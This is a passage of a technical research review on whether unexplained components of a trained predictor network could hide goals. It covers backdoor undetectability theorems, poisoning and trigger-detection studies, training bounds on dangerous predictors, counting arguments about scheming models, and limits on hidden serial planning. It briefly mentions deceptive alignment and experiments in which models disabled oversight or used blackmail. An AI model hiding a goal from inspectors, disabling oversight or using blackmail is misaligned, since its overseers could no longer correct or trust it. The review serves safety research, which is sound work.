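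Christiano and colleagues proved, under two cryptographic assumptions, that polynomial-size Boolean circuits are not efficiently defendable. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and that programs can be efficiently obfuscated so that no efficient test can distinguish the obfuscated versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Under these assumptions, the attacker needs to change the answer on only one input, and a polynomial-time defender given the complete circuit and the trigger can do only negligibly better than guessing. With unlimited time, the defender could use the information in the circuit to win almost every game, because ε is so small that its product with the VC dimension is close to zero.

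Small decision trees are at the other extreme. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about the input, and each answer determines the next question, until the path ends at a leaf that holds the output. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can detect a trigger in the time it takes to evaluate the tree once, by counting the questions on the input's path and rejecting the input if there are too many.

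Suppose the trees have at most 100 leaves and the original and backdoored trees disagree on fewer than one input in a million. The defender rejects any input whose path has ten or more questions. Fewer than one random input in a thousand reaches any particular leaf that deep, so the original tree causes a false alarm less than 10 per cent of the time. The two trees disagree on every input that follows the same paths as the trigger in both trees, so these inputs must make up less than a millionth of all inputs. The two paths must therefore have at least 20 questions between them. If the original tree's path has fewer than ten, the backdoored tree's path must have more than ten and the defender rejects the trigger, so the confidence is at least 90 per cent.

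This defence depends on all inputs being equally likely, and real records are not. For example, a pump that vibrates is also more likely to run hot, so the number of questions on a path no longer determines how many records follow it. Christiano and colleagues suspect that similar methods would work for other functions built from constant pieces, perhaps even with unequal probabilities.

A "mechanistic" defence looks at how a function computed its answer instead of learning from its other answers. Such defences come closest to what interpretability researchers do, but checking each component for unusual activity isn't enough. The researcher Thomas Read found two logical formulas that disagree on a single input, although every gate in the altered formula receives each possible pattern of inputs at least one time in eight. The exception shows up only when the altered formula is rewritten in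 an equivalent form. With 21 input variables, the rewritten formula has a part that is active on about one random input in a million.

### Which patches investigators could check

If investigators have fully explained the core of a network, they can treat it as fixed, and the class includes only the possible patches. A patch that takes b bits to describe has at most 2^b possible versions. Producing every pattern of answers on k inputs takes 2^k versions, so the VC dimension is at most b, no matter how complicated the core is.

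The factory patch adds a fixed amount to the log-odds when a vibrating pump's record carries a certain code. With 1,000 possible codes and 16 possible amounts, there are 16,000 possible versions, so specifying one takes 14 bits. The goal-directed patch in the previous section was a single neuron that compared two of the core's predictions. Specifying which two neurons it read took 40 bits, and three weights of 16 bits each would bring the total to 88. The table gives the confidence that a defender with unlimited computing time could guarantee if ε is one in a million.

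| What the patch could be | VC dimension | Guaranteed confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed addition for one of 1,000 codes | At most 14 | 0.9998 |
| One neuron that reads two others | At most 88 | 0.9987 |
| A lookup table with 10,000 free entries | 10,000 | 0.85 |
| A network with a million free weights | About a million | 0.50 |

The check is also fast for the fixed addition, because the defender could try all 16,000 versions. More generally, investigators can check a lookup-like patch efficiently if they know that it comes from a simple, learnable class. They can't try all 2^88 versions of the single neuron one by one, although a cleverer search might succeed. If they know only that the patch is some circuit of polynomial size, the negative theorem applies, and no efficient method works for every patch, though some would still be easy to check.

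The word "idiosyncratic" in the argument for non-agency covers two different kinds of patch. A patch may look idiosyncratic because it is a short list of exceptions, which investigators can verify, or because nobody can describe what it computes. The unlabelled neurons in the arithmetic study by Nikankin and colleagues are the second kind, at least until someone finds a better description.

Even a successful check does not show that a patch is harmless. Suppose the factory's sensors are unusually good, and the correction for them affects one record in ten million. A sample of 200,000 records has only a 2 per cent chance of including an affected record, so nearly all the relearned networks would lack the correction, and the defender would reject the factory's record. The method would treat a malicious correction the same way, because it detects rare responses but not their purpose.

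### A special response is not a planner

The definitions of undetectability have the same limitation. They concern a network that responds differently to certain inputs, but a patch is goal-directed only if its response depends on the expected outcome. A backdoor can be a fixed reaction to a trigger, in which case the purpose belongs to the adversary who knows the triggers and decides when to use them. A network with its own goal would have to recognize opportunities without that help, and an inspector might be able to see the computation that does this. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a mechanistic defence could look for the process by which a model infers that it is no longer in training, since this process would be inactive on most random inputs.

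The backdoors of Bogdanov and colleagues resemble a planner even less. They let the trainer take any input and find a very different one that gets nearly the same output. In the pump network, this could mean altering the record of a worn bearing until the first layer's output is almost the same as for the record of a sound one. The trainer uses knowledge about the network to do this, and the network may not contain any extra machinery.

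Statistical undetectability limits what such a backdoor can hide. If the total variation distance between clean and backdoored networks is 0.05, no property can be more than 5 percentage points more common in one group than in the other. This includes containing goal-directed computation, even if nobody knows how to test for it. If one clean network in a thousand contained such computation, at most 5.1 per cent of the backdoored ones would. An adversary therefore can't use this method to put such computation into most backdoored networks unless clean training already produces it about as often.

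The weaker, computational guarantee of Goldwasser and colleagues doesn't impose this limit. It implies only that no efficient test can distinguish the two collections, and there may be no efficient test for goal-directed computation. So the theorems don't rule out a white-box undetectable planner, but they also don't show that one exists in any network of practical interest.

### Conditions that training can install

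In all these theorems, an adversary chooses the weights, the function or the randomness used in training. Ordinary training has no such adversary. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a theorem about attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those examples installs a hidden condition, the training procedure is itself an efficient way to learn the condition, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and recover it. Training on labels therefore can't install a condition that is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn.

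Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using one condition that was easy to learn and another that was very hard to learn through gradient-based training. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models recognized the easy condition with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93 per cent. On the hard condition, both sides' models scored within two percentage points of the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The attacker's models still classified 82 to 87 per cent of their own training examples correctly, so they had memorized many answers without learning the rule.

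By analogy, ordinary training is unlikely to produce a patch with a cryptographically secure trigger, because gradient descent would have to find a condition that efficient learners can't find. But Kaneko's defender starts with labelled examples of the trigger, and Kaneko stresses that access to the weights doesn't by itself provide those examples. Investigators who suspect a learned goal don't know which inputs would activate it, so they have no such examples.

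Tests on deliberately trained backdoors are encouraging. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that backdoored models often have distinctive patterns in their weights. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found triggers without running the suspect model. The method compares the model's weights with those of the trusted model it was fine-tuned from, then measures how unusual the changes are for each vocabulary token, relative to a few clean fine-tuned models. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase.

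However, the method had found a trace of the trigger, not the mechanism of the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method had examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time. The method also needs a trusted earlier version of the model for comparison. Investigators may not have one for an inference network trained from scratch, because its patches could have formed together with its core.

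Learned patches may also leave weaker traces than planted ones. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models, each trained to have one narrow behaviour. An automated investigator could reliably work out the behaviour from differences in activations, even on unrelated text. According to the paper, part of this success came from the artificial training, and diverse data with many objectives would probably leave much weaker and more scattered signals. Success with planted behaviours is therefore limited evidence that the same tools would find a goal learned in ordinary training.

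The game has a similar weakness, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge. They study backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and badly when it finds signs that training is over. In that case the trigger isn't random, because it depends on the model's own reasoning. Relearning may also fail. It works in the game because a new sample probably misses the trigger, so the new function lacks the backdoor. But if ordinary training produced the goal, a similar training process might produce it again in every relearned copy, and the copies would then all vote for the bad answer.

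### Hardness in ordinary networks

The negative theorems show that some networks defeat every efficient inspector, but not that typical trained networks do. Christiano and colleagues think it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything like the obfuscated circuit in their proof. They find it much more plausible, though, that trained networks are obfuscated in an informal sense, since researchers still struggle to reverse-engineer them.

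Bogdanov and colleagues go further and argue that natural components of neural networks already have cryptographic properties. Their main example is a random matrix that compresses data while approximately preserving distances, a standard tool in machine learning. No efficient algorithm can find two different whole-number inputs that such a matrix maps to almost the same output, under assumptions similar to those behind quantum-resistant encryption. Such pairs exist in every network that meets the paper's conditions, even if nobody has tampered with it.

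This is a serious objection to any claim that ordinary networks are fully open to inspection. Hardness of this kind could make it impossible to certify that the pump network never confuses two very different records, even if nobody had attacked the network. But the hard problem is finding particular pairs of inputs. Working out what a given patch computes, or whether it responds to outcomes, may not be hard. The result also requires a first layer that stays random, whereas ordinary training usually adjusts every layer.

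*Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (2026) studied when it is hard to find two inputs with exactly the same output in a one-layer network with binary inputs and outputs. The difficulty depends on the ratio of outputs to inputs and on the activation function, which turns each neuron's total input into its output. Finding a matching pair is sometimes easy, and for an intermediate range of networks there is no known proof that it is hard. An investigator therefore can't assume that an unexplained component is cryptographically hard to analyze just because it is part of a neural network.

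Unlike the defender in the game, investigators can also study how the network was trained. In the circuit theorem, the attacker uses a secret key, and a defender who had it could easily detect the trigger. The Alignment Research Center suggests that knowledge of the training process could similarly help detect a learned goal. Developers can keep an inference network's training data, its random starting weights and copies of the network from every stage of training. They could then look for when a patch appeared and which examples strengthened it, even if they couldn't interpret the finished patch.

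## Would ordinary training put a goal into the patches?

The archive of a training run may show when a patch appeared, but it would help to know beforehand how likely training is to produce a goal. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes LawZero's planned Predictor as having no agency at the start or end of training. It starts from random weights, which are very unlikely to contain a persistent goal because such a goal requires many coordinated choices. It is trained towards the honest posterior, which has no preference about what happens. The difficulty is keeping the network from picking up a goal during training.

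### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

Bengio and colleagues argue that this is improbable, at least for harms that no single wrong answer could cause. One of their examples is a Predictor that checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To do severe damage to 100 healthy users, the chatbot would have to influence each of them gradually, and the Predictor would have to misjudge perhaps 100 critical replies per user as safe. That makes 10,000 errors in the same direction. If one predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. This calculation is only an illustration, and the paper's theorem doesn't assume independence.

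Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, uses the board game Go to make the same point. Suppose one move in 100 is good enough against a reasonable opponent and a player needs about 100 such moves to win. Random play then succeeds with probability 0.01^100, or 10^−200. In base-2 logarithms, this is 664 bits, or 6.64 bits per move. Bengio treats this number as a score for agency and argues that the share of predictors that can steer towards an outcome shrinks exponentially as the score rises.

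The theorem compares predictors within a loss band, the set of predictors whose training error lies within the same narrow range. A predictor counts as dangerous if releasing its answers, even with the guardrail switched on, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering. The theorem states that at every step of training

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

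R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band when the weights are random. C_bad is an upper limit on how much training can multiply the dangerous fraction of any band. After training, the dangerous fraction of each band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is an average of these fractions, so it can't be higher than that either. With invented numbers, if no band starts with more than two dangerous predictors in a billion and training multiplies the fraction by at most 50, the probability is at most one in ten million.

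The theorem limits danger, which is a narrower category than agency. A patch that exaggerates one report to shut down one pump needs only one error, so the argument from coordination doesn't show that such patches are rare. To support the claim that the patches aren't agents, we would also have to explain why training wouldn't produce small goals like this one.

### What consequence-invariant training rules out

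The case for a small C_bad depends on consequence-invariant training, which bans rewarding a predictor for the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues apply this ban to the training objective, the rule for updating the weights and the choice among saved versions of the network. It covers actual effects as well as those that somebody predicts or wants.

Developers could easily break this rule by accident. Suppose they train the network on what happens after each of the self-fulfilling forecasts of a bank failure from the first section. They reward only accuracy, using log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 5 per cent keeps depositors calm and has an average loss of 0.20, while a forecast of 90 per cent has an average loss of 0.33, so training favours keeping depositors calm. But if a forecast of 99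 per cent caused 99 per cent of banks to fail, its average loss would be only 0.06, and the same training would favour ruining banks.

Training on a fixed dataset avoids this problem because a forecast can't change what the records contain. Bengio adds that training must also not reward answers for their anticipated effects. Otherwise a network might learn to give biased answers that persuade engineers to provide more computing power, because the extra power would reduce its future errors. Observations made after release may enter the dataset for a later training run, but only as ordinary records.

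Bengio and colleagues also define consequence-invariance formally, using symmetry. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats each predictor the same as its counterpart under every relabelling of future events that leaves the past alone and preserves all prior probabilities. In their example, a point moves one step left or right along a number line each moment. The published probability of a step to the right becomes the true probability if it is between 1/4 and 3/4. A predictor could steer the point towards +5 by publishing 3/4 when the point is to the left of +5 and 1/4 when it is to the right. All its forecasts would be accurate. Exchanging left and right turns it into a predictor that steers towards −5, so a predictor that stays the same under this exchange can't favour +5 over −5. It could still steer towards 0, which the exchange leaves in place.

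However, the requirement applies to the training process, not to each predictor along the way. If the random starting point is symmetric too, training is as likely to produce a predictor that steers towards +5 as one that steers towards −5, but this doesn't make either unlikely. A goal with 999 equally likely alternatives has a probability of at most one in 1,000, if no predictor can pursue more than one of these goals. But this offers no protection if all 1,000 goals lead to the same harm, and the paper cites theoretical arguments that agents with almost any goal tend to seek power and preserve themselves. The symmetry therefore can't replace the claim that training gives no signal towards danger. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relationship between the two requirements to future work.

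### How a large C_bad cancels a small R_shell

Competent predictors are also extremely rare among random networks, yet training finds them. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated that random weights have a one in 10^360,000,000 chance of almost exactly reproducing the behaviour of Pythia 31M, a small language model. That is about 1.2 billion bits, compared with 664 for Go. The estimate is uncertain and covers only near-copies of one model. Competent models of all kinds must be more common, but they are still too rare to find by guessing. Arguments from rarity fail when a selection process favours the rare thing. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares them with the creationist claim that working proteins are too rare for evolution to have found.

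Bengio and colleagues reply that training rewards competence, not harm. A network can become competent step by step because each gain lowers the loss, but training gives no such signal of progress toward a coordinated pattern of false reassurance. For C_bad to be large, gradients and other quantities that guide training would have to accidentally carry information about which equally accurate predictors are dangerous.

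Given this reply, training wouldn't select for danger, so the case depends on how large a danger could arise by accident. The table combines invented values of C_bad with the rarity from the Go illustration.

| R_shell | C_bad | Limit on the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−200 | 10 | 10^−199 |
| 10^−200 | 10^100 | 10^−100 |
| 10^−200 | 10^198 | 0.01 |
| 10^−200 | 10^200 | 1, which is no limit at all |

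A general routine for finding good moves lets a network find all 100 moves, so a factor of 10^198 doesn't require an implausible series of 100 separate coincidences. If training installed such a routine in one network out of a hundred, it would raise the fraction from 10^−200 to 0.01, a factor of 10^198. C_bad could therefore be huge if a mechanism that training builds for some benign reason also produces coordinated errors.

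An appendix to the paper divides the bound for a single loss band into four parts:

dangerous fraction ≤ exp(K_train + K_start + log N − dΨ).

The last term, dΨ, measures how rare dangerous predictors would be under a neutral spread of predictors across the band. Here d is roughly the number of questions a predictor can answer. N counts the patterns of error that could cause the harm. K_start allows for the non-neutral spread that random weights produce, and K_train allows for accidental information in the training signals.

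The last term can dominate the others. Suppose that there are d = 10,000 dimensions and that 100 of them matter to the harm. Suppose also that a predictor is dangerous if those 100 account for at least 5 per cent of its total squared deviation from the honest posterior. If deviations are equally likely in every direction, those 100 dimensions typically account for 1 per cent, and the fraction of predictors that reach 5 per cent is less than 10^−89.

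Real networks aren't so even. They have flat directions, along which the weights can change a lot with little effect on the loss, and these make up much of the volume of a loss band. According to the appendix, dangerous predictors could be far more common if the harmful errors lie along flat directions. Patches that act on rare inputs are natural candidates for such errors, because they barely affect the loss. The design therefore requires at least a fixed share of the training weight to go to questions about harm, so that errors on those questions affect the loss more.

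Bengio and colleagues expect K_train to grow with the number of coordinated errors rather than with the much larger d. This would be enough if dΨ does grow with d. In the Go illustration, though, the rarity comes from the 100 moves alone. The natural logarithm of 10^200 is about 460, or 4.6 for each move, so a K_train of 4.6 per move would cancel the rarity.

Researchers could test parts of this argument by training many predictors, sorting them into narrow loss bands and searching for dangerous ones. Finding many in one band would refute the claim that R_shell is small. Researchers could also check whether gradients or other training signals predict which of several equally accurate networks show some stand-in for danger. If they do, that would suggest K_train is large. But these tests can't certify safety, because no sample could distinguish a fraction of 10^−20 from zero. According to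 the paper, neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice.

The paper has a fallback argument that doesn't depend on C_bad. If the honest posterior is safe behind the guardrail, a predictor that gets close enough to it is also safe. This argument covers only the end of training, and developers will always stop somewhat before then.

### Does training favour some solutions over others?

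The closest measurements of C_bad come from research on why neural networks generalize. According to the volume hypothesis, solutions that work well on new data occupy far more of the space of possible weights than solutions that don't, and training mostly finds solutions that occupy more space. In the strongest version, among equally accurate networks, training produces each one with probability exactly proportional to its share of random weights, which would make C_bad about 1.

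Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained small networks between 10,000 and a million times per experiment. They counted how often each pattern of answers to the test questions appeared, then compared these frequencies with estimates for random networks that fit the same training data. The frequencies matched closely on several tasks, with smaller differences that depended on the training method. This is encouraging, but a million runs are too few to check the match for patterns that random networks produce once in 10^20 tries, and dangerous predictors are supposed to be that rare.

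Later results are more mixed. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) estimated how many networks of a simple type reach each combination of training and test accuracy. Ordinary training generalized better than random sampling, but its advantage tended to shrink as the training set grew from 30 to 600 images. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proved that random sampling generalizes worse as networks get wider and better as they get deeper. So we can't assume C_bad is close to 1 for every architecture. These studies also measured overall accuracy, which a patch on rare inputs would hardly affect.

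Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest version of the hypothesis is probably false for real networks, but one of their experiments supports a small R_shell. They trained an image classifier with an extra term that encouraged it to fail on a separate set of images. This "poisoned" network occupied a smaller volume than a normal one, even when they measured the volume on training images that both networks handled alike. The extra behaviour seems to have made the network more complex, and more complex behaviour occupies less volume. Training still reached the poisoned network, but only because the researchers rewarded the failures.

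### Counting arguments about hidden goals

A counting argument can also make hidden goals seem likely. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith considers models that scheme, meaning that they behave well in training to gain power later. He assumes that a model has goals, understands its situation and performs nearly as well as possible in training. Many different goals would give such a model a reason to scheme, so he asks why we would expect training to have produced a goal that wouldn't.

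*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* rejects this inference. The number of possible goals matters only if training is about equally likely to produce each of them, which nobody has shown. Among the functions that fit the training examples, far more fail on new data than generalize, so a similar count would lead us to expect trained networks to fail on new data, but they usually generalize.

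The optimistic and pessimistic counts could both be right, because they start from different groups. Carlsmith counts goals among models that already have goals, while Bengio and colleagues count dangerous predictors among all those with the same loss. Few predictors may have goals, and most of the goals they could have may be harmful. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether training would produce a goal-directed network.

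Both counts also depend on how we measure the space of networks. Pakman and colleagues review evidence that random weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones. A simple mechanism can cause a long list of errors. The single-neuron patch described earlier, which reads two of the core's predictions, takes about 88 bits to specify. If those bits were set at random, the patch would appear with a probability of 2^−88, or about 3 × 10^−27, no matter how many answers it changed. That is still vastly larger than 10^−20,000.

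This calculation favours the patch because it assumes that the core already predicts correctly and that the patch leaves the network in the same loss band. Even so, it shows why multiplying the probabilities of separate errors can greatly understate R_shell. We need to know how complicated the cause is as well as how many errors it produces.

### Planning that helps with prediction

Ordinary training can favor planning routines simply because they help a network predict people and other agents. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in five language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. One task was to continue the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because the word after it is "accountant".

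Hanna and Ameisen found internal features that represented "accountant" before the model wrote "an". Switching these features off made the model worse at choosing "an", and strengthening them often corrected its mistakes. Only the largest model did consistently well. When the models wrote rhyming couplets, they often chose a rhyme in advance but seldom shaped the line to lead up to it.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) warns against treating every such representation as a plan. In three families of models, the researchers could decode information compatible with planning at the line break. But interventions showed that most of the models, including all the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models tested, relied on the last word of the previous line instead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes the look-ahead in chess and Sokoban networks as task-specific and limited to a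 fixed horizon. Training on prediction can reward planning, but researchers haven't shown that it produces a general routine that the network would apply to any outcome.

Such a planning routine would become a goal-directed patch if the network used it to choose its own reports. The Predictor could already forecast the effects of its own answers, and Bengio and colleagues suggest adding toy cases to its training in which forecasts affect outcomes. But training on fixed records does not push the network to combine this ability with its planning routine. If it slants a report to bring about a shutdown, the report becomes less accurate and the loss rises.

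The size of this penalty depends on how often the patch is active. In the pump example, raising an honest estimate from 0.73 to 0.80 adds about 0.015 to the average log loss on the affected records. The overall loss rises by 0.00015 if one record in 100 is affected, but by only 0.000000015 if one in a million is, an increase that random variation between batches of training data could easily hide. Training therefore discourages a patch much more strongly when it distorts reports often.

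A patch that stays inactive throughout training receives no penalty. Two networks might both plan on behalf of the agents they predict, while one would also plan for itself in situations missing from the training data. Both would have the same training loss. There is still some reason to expect the network without its own goal, because predicting agents well requires keeping track of which goal belongs to whom, but no training example requires the network to have a goal of its own. This makes a hidden goal less likely, but it doesn't provide an estimate of C_bad.

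### What happens to the parts nobody can explain

*Lurking in the Noise* is more pessimistic, because training optimizes the unexplained parts of a network along with the rest. It tells the story of a biologist whose model of a bacterium explains 90 per cent of the variation in how much protein it makes. None of the bacterium's known proteins work above 40 °C, so the biologist heats everything to that temperature to sterilize it. But the other 10 per cent of the variation comes from folded strands of RNA. In the heat, one of these strands opens and starts production of protective proteins, and the bacterium survives and kills the biologist.

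The essay predicts something similar in neural networks. Features that share the same neurons interfere with each other, and this interference counts as noise in an explanation based on separate features. Training can arrange the features in many ways, and it will favour one in which the interference is useful.

This is a good reason not to dismiss patches as random leftovers, but whether they are hostile depends on what the training rewards. One reader objected that even dangerous bacteria evolve to spread, not to kill, and the reply conceded the point. In an inference network trained on fixed records, the same pressure would shape the unexplained parts to make predictions more accurate. The essay's warning applies much more directly if developers train a network to look harmless to interpretability tools, because this could push harmful computation into parts the tools can't detect.

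Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change to it would affect the loss. If a patch is inactive on every training example, and small changes to its weights wouldn't activate it, its gradient is zero, so training does nothing to build or preserve it. The patch could still appear by chance or as a by-product of something useful.

Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, should gradually remove such a patch. If it removed 0.01 per cent per step, a weight that received no gradient for 100,000 steps would shrink to about 0.005 per cent of its original size. A neuron's effect would shrink even faster, because it depends on both incoming and outgoing weights.

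Experiments on small networks fit this picture. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), networks learning a mathematical operation first memorized the training examples, then developed a general method. Weight decay then pushed the networks to drop the memorized answers, which needed larger weights than the general method. This took tens of thousands of passes through the data. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) also attributes the disappearance of memorization circuits to weight decay, although its criterion for which circuits survive is only a heuristic.

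Weight decay doesn't always eliminate the less efficient of two circuits. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) analyses circuits that produce the same outputs on the training data but need weights of different sizes. Depending on how the weight-decay penalty grows with a circuit's strength, either only the most efficient circuit remains or all of them keep some strength.

To illustrate both cases, suppose two circuits must supply a combined signal of 1, and the second incurs four times the penalty of the first for the same signal. If the penalty grows with the square of the signal, the total penalty is lowest when the first circuit supplies 0.8 and the second supplies 0.2. If it grows with the square root, the total is lowest when the first circuit supplies the whole signal. The second circuit survives in the squared case, but it still contributes to the output, so this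 isn't evidence that an inactive circuit would survive.

The form of decay also matters. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) examined a language model with 30 million weights and found that 24 per cent of the units in its feed-forward layers were nearly unused under one common form of decay. Balancing the decay for each unit reduced this to 1.3 per cent, and another standard method left 0.9 per cent. These units may be little more than spare capacity, which a network could later use for a related task. But their number shows that training doesn't automatically use every part of a network.

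Training can weaken even useful computation. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) studied networks that first learned to pick up a task from examples in the input, then lost much of this ability as they came to rely on answers stored in their weights. Applying weight decay only to the feed-forward layers, which seem to hold the stored answers, made the ability last longer, so weight decay can preserve one mechanism by weakening another that competes with it.

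None of these studies put a dormant goal into a network to see how long it would last, but they suggest that an entirely unused patch is unlikely to survive long training with evenly applied decay. But if a patch improves predictions on a few rare records, the gradient gives it some support. Such a patch may also depend on machinery in the core that training maintains for other reasons, so that only a few weights of its own need support.

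### Imitation and reinforcement

The case against hidden goals is weaker for networks that learn by imitating people. Part of it still applies, because predicting the next word of a fixed text doesn't reward a network for its effects on the world. But a network has to reproduce goal-directed writing to predict it well, which is why LawZero counts pre-training as a source of implicit agency. Contextualization is meant to protect the Predictor from this.

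Bengio and colleagues also specify that the Predictor doesn't start from a pretrained language model. R_shell is defined for networks before training, and a language model has already learned to imitate agents. If developers turned one into an inference network, they could no longer rely on the argument that random weights rarely contain a coordinated goal. They could start from a language model to compare training methods, as the paper suggests, but the original estimate of R_shell wouldn't apply.

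Reinforcement learning from real outcomes removes the main reason to expect a small C_bad. If a Go program is rewarded for winning, each improvement makes further improvement easier to find, and programs that learn by playing against themselves regularly find strategies that random play would almost never produce. Taufeeque and colleagues' Sokoban network learned to plan through the same general kind of training. LawZero cites 2024 work by Margaret Li and colleagues on a trade-off in which reinforcement learning makes a language model act more like a coherent agent but predict the full range of human text less faithfully.

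LawZero also discusses experiments in which language models disabled oversight or used blackmail. The experiments show that trained models can pursue goals their developers didn't intend. They are weaker evidence about how those goals arose, because the models had been trained by both imitation and reinforcement, and some of the scenarios were contrived.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always reward effects on the world. For example, developers could use it to reward accurate answers to questions about past events, which the network can't influence. This is less clear if the network writes out its reasoning before it answers, because training then rewards each step of the reasoning for leading to a good score. That is a limited form of selecting outputs for their outcomes, and we don't know whether it would carry over to outcomes in the world.

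Feedback from the world can also enter after a network has been trained safely. Suppose the developers of the pump network train it on archived records, then adjust it every month to reduce breakdowns at the factory. Exaggerated estimates of wear would lead to more shutdowns and fewer breakdowns, so the adjustments would reward the kind of patch that the original training discouraged.

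## How can the optimization capacity of an unexplained component be bounded?

Neither inspection nor careful training can guarantee that a patch has no goal, so investigators may have to settle for a limit on what it could achieve if it had one. Optimization capacity expresses this limit in bits. If an outcome has probability p without the component, and the component reliably brings it about, then the component has a capacity of at least log₂(1/p) bits. That is 1 bit for the result of a coin toss and about 20 bits for a one-in-a-million event. Capacity can also be measured in nats, using natural logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so the one-in-a-million event takes about 13.8 nats.

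### How much planning fits into one pass

A transformer's forward pass takes the input through a fixed number of layers. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) proved that this restricts what the transformer can compute in one pass, assuming that the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. The proof replaces the transformer with a threshold circuit, whose gates can check whether at least a given number of their inputs are 1. The circuit's depth, the number of gates on its longest path, grows with the number of layers but not with the input length. Its size grows only polynomially with the input length. The problems that such circuits can solve form the class TC⁰.

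Making a network wider does little to expand what it can compute. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) proves that a transformer of constant depth stays within TC⁰ even if its width grows polynomially and it has many blank tokens as working space. The limit is tighter with constant precision, and *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) points out that such a network can't count once the input is long enough.

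TC⁰ circuits probably can't solve every planning problem. Checking whether some sequence of moves reaches a goal is much like checking whether roads connect two towns on a map, and *Let Me Think!* (2025) relies on the common conjecture that TC⁰ circuits can't do this for every map. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, cite a related result about Markov decision processes, the standard model of acting step by step when outcomes are partly random. Under widely believed conjectures, even circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input size can't solve every planning problem in this model. The three researchers conclude that a network of limited depth would struggle to do a lot of planning in one pass.

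These results concern problems of unlimited size, so they don't rule out short plans. The chess network described earlier looked several moves ahead with only 15 layers. The single-neuron patch that compares two of the core's predictions needs only a few steps, so no theorem of this type could rule it out.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a network's opaque serial depth as the number of steps in the longest path through its computation that doesn't pass through anything people can interpret, such as the words of a model's written reasoning. Each step combines at most two numbers, so adding 1,000 numbers in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, takes ten steps. They calculated upper limits on this depth of 4,490 steps for the smallest Gemma 3 model they examined and 11,662 for the largest.

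Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer with L layers, activation vectors of d numbers and an input of S tokens:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. For 32 layers, d = 4,096 and S = 8,192, this comes to 78 steps per layer and 2,496 in total. Doubling the width would add only 4 steps per layer, while doubling the number of layers would double the depth. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model that reasons in text with a depth above 17,000.

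In this example, a patch that occupies three layers has at most 234 serial steps of its own. This limits how far ahead it can work things out, but not how many options it can compare, because a wide network can compare many at once. The limit is also looser if the patch can read the core's predictions. In layer 30, such a patch benefits from 29 layers of earlier work, or about 2,260 steps.

Feeding outputs back into the network raises the limit further. For a transformer that runs the same layers in a loop, Sheffield and colleagues multiply the depth of one loop by the number of loops. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that refines a block of text over as many as 48 steps. Its opaque depth is up to 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if people can't interpret the information that passes between steps, but only 1.1 times if they can. Brown-Cohen and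 colleagues note that a memory of uninterpretable activations that persists between queries would remove the limit, because hidden work could accumulate there indefinitely.

Readable text is safer to feed back. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Ceiling of a Task* that running a transformer any constant number of times still amounts to a shallow circuit. Only a chain of reasoning that grows with the problem can take it beyond that. They trained small transformers to multiply long sequences of elements from a mathematical group, a task on which shallow circuits can do no better than guess. The networks solved every length tested when they had a written chain, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased it. Planning that needs this much serial work would therefore have to pass through the text, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone reading the text could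 understand the planning.

### What small shifts in the answers can achieve

A patch that can compute a great deal may still be harmless if it can hardly change the output. Suppose a patch can shift the log-odds of a yes/no answer by at most 0.1 on any input, and the network samples each answer according to its probability. The patch can then make "yes" only slightly more or less likely.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much the patch changes the distribution of answers. It is the average of

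ln(probability with the patch / probability without it)

over the answers that the network gives with the patch. If the log-odds of "yes" are θ without the patch and θ + δ with it, this works out as

KL = A(θ) − A(θ + δ) + δ × A′(θ + δ), where A(θ) = ln(1 + e^θ).

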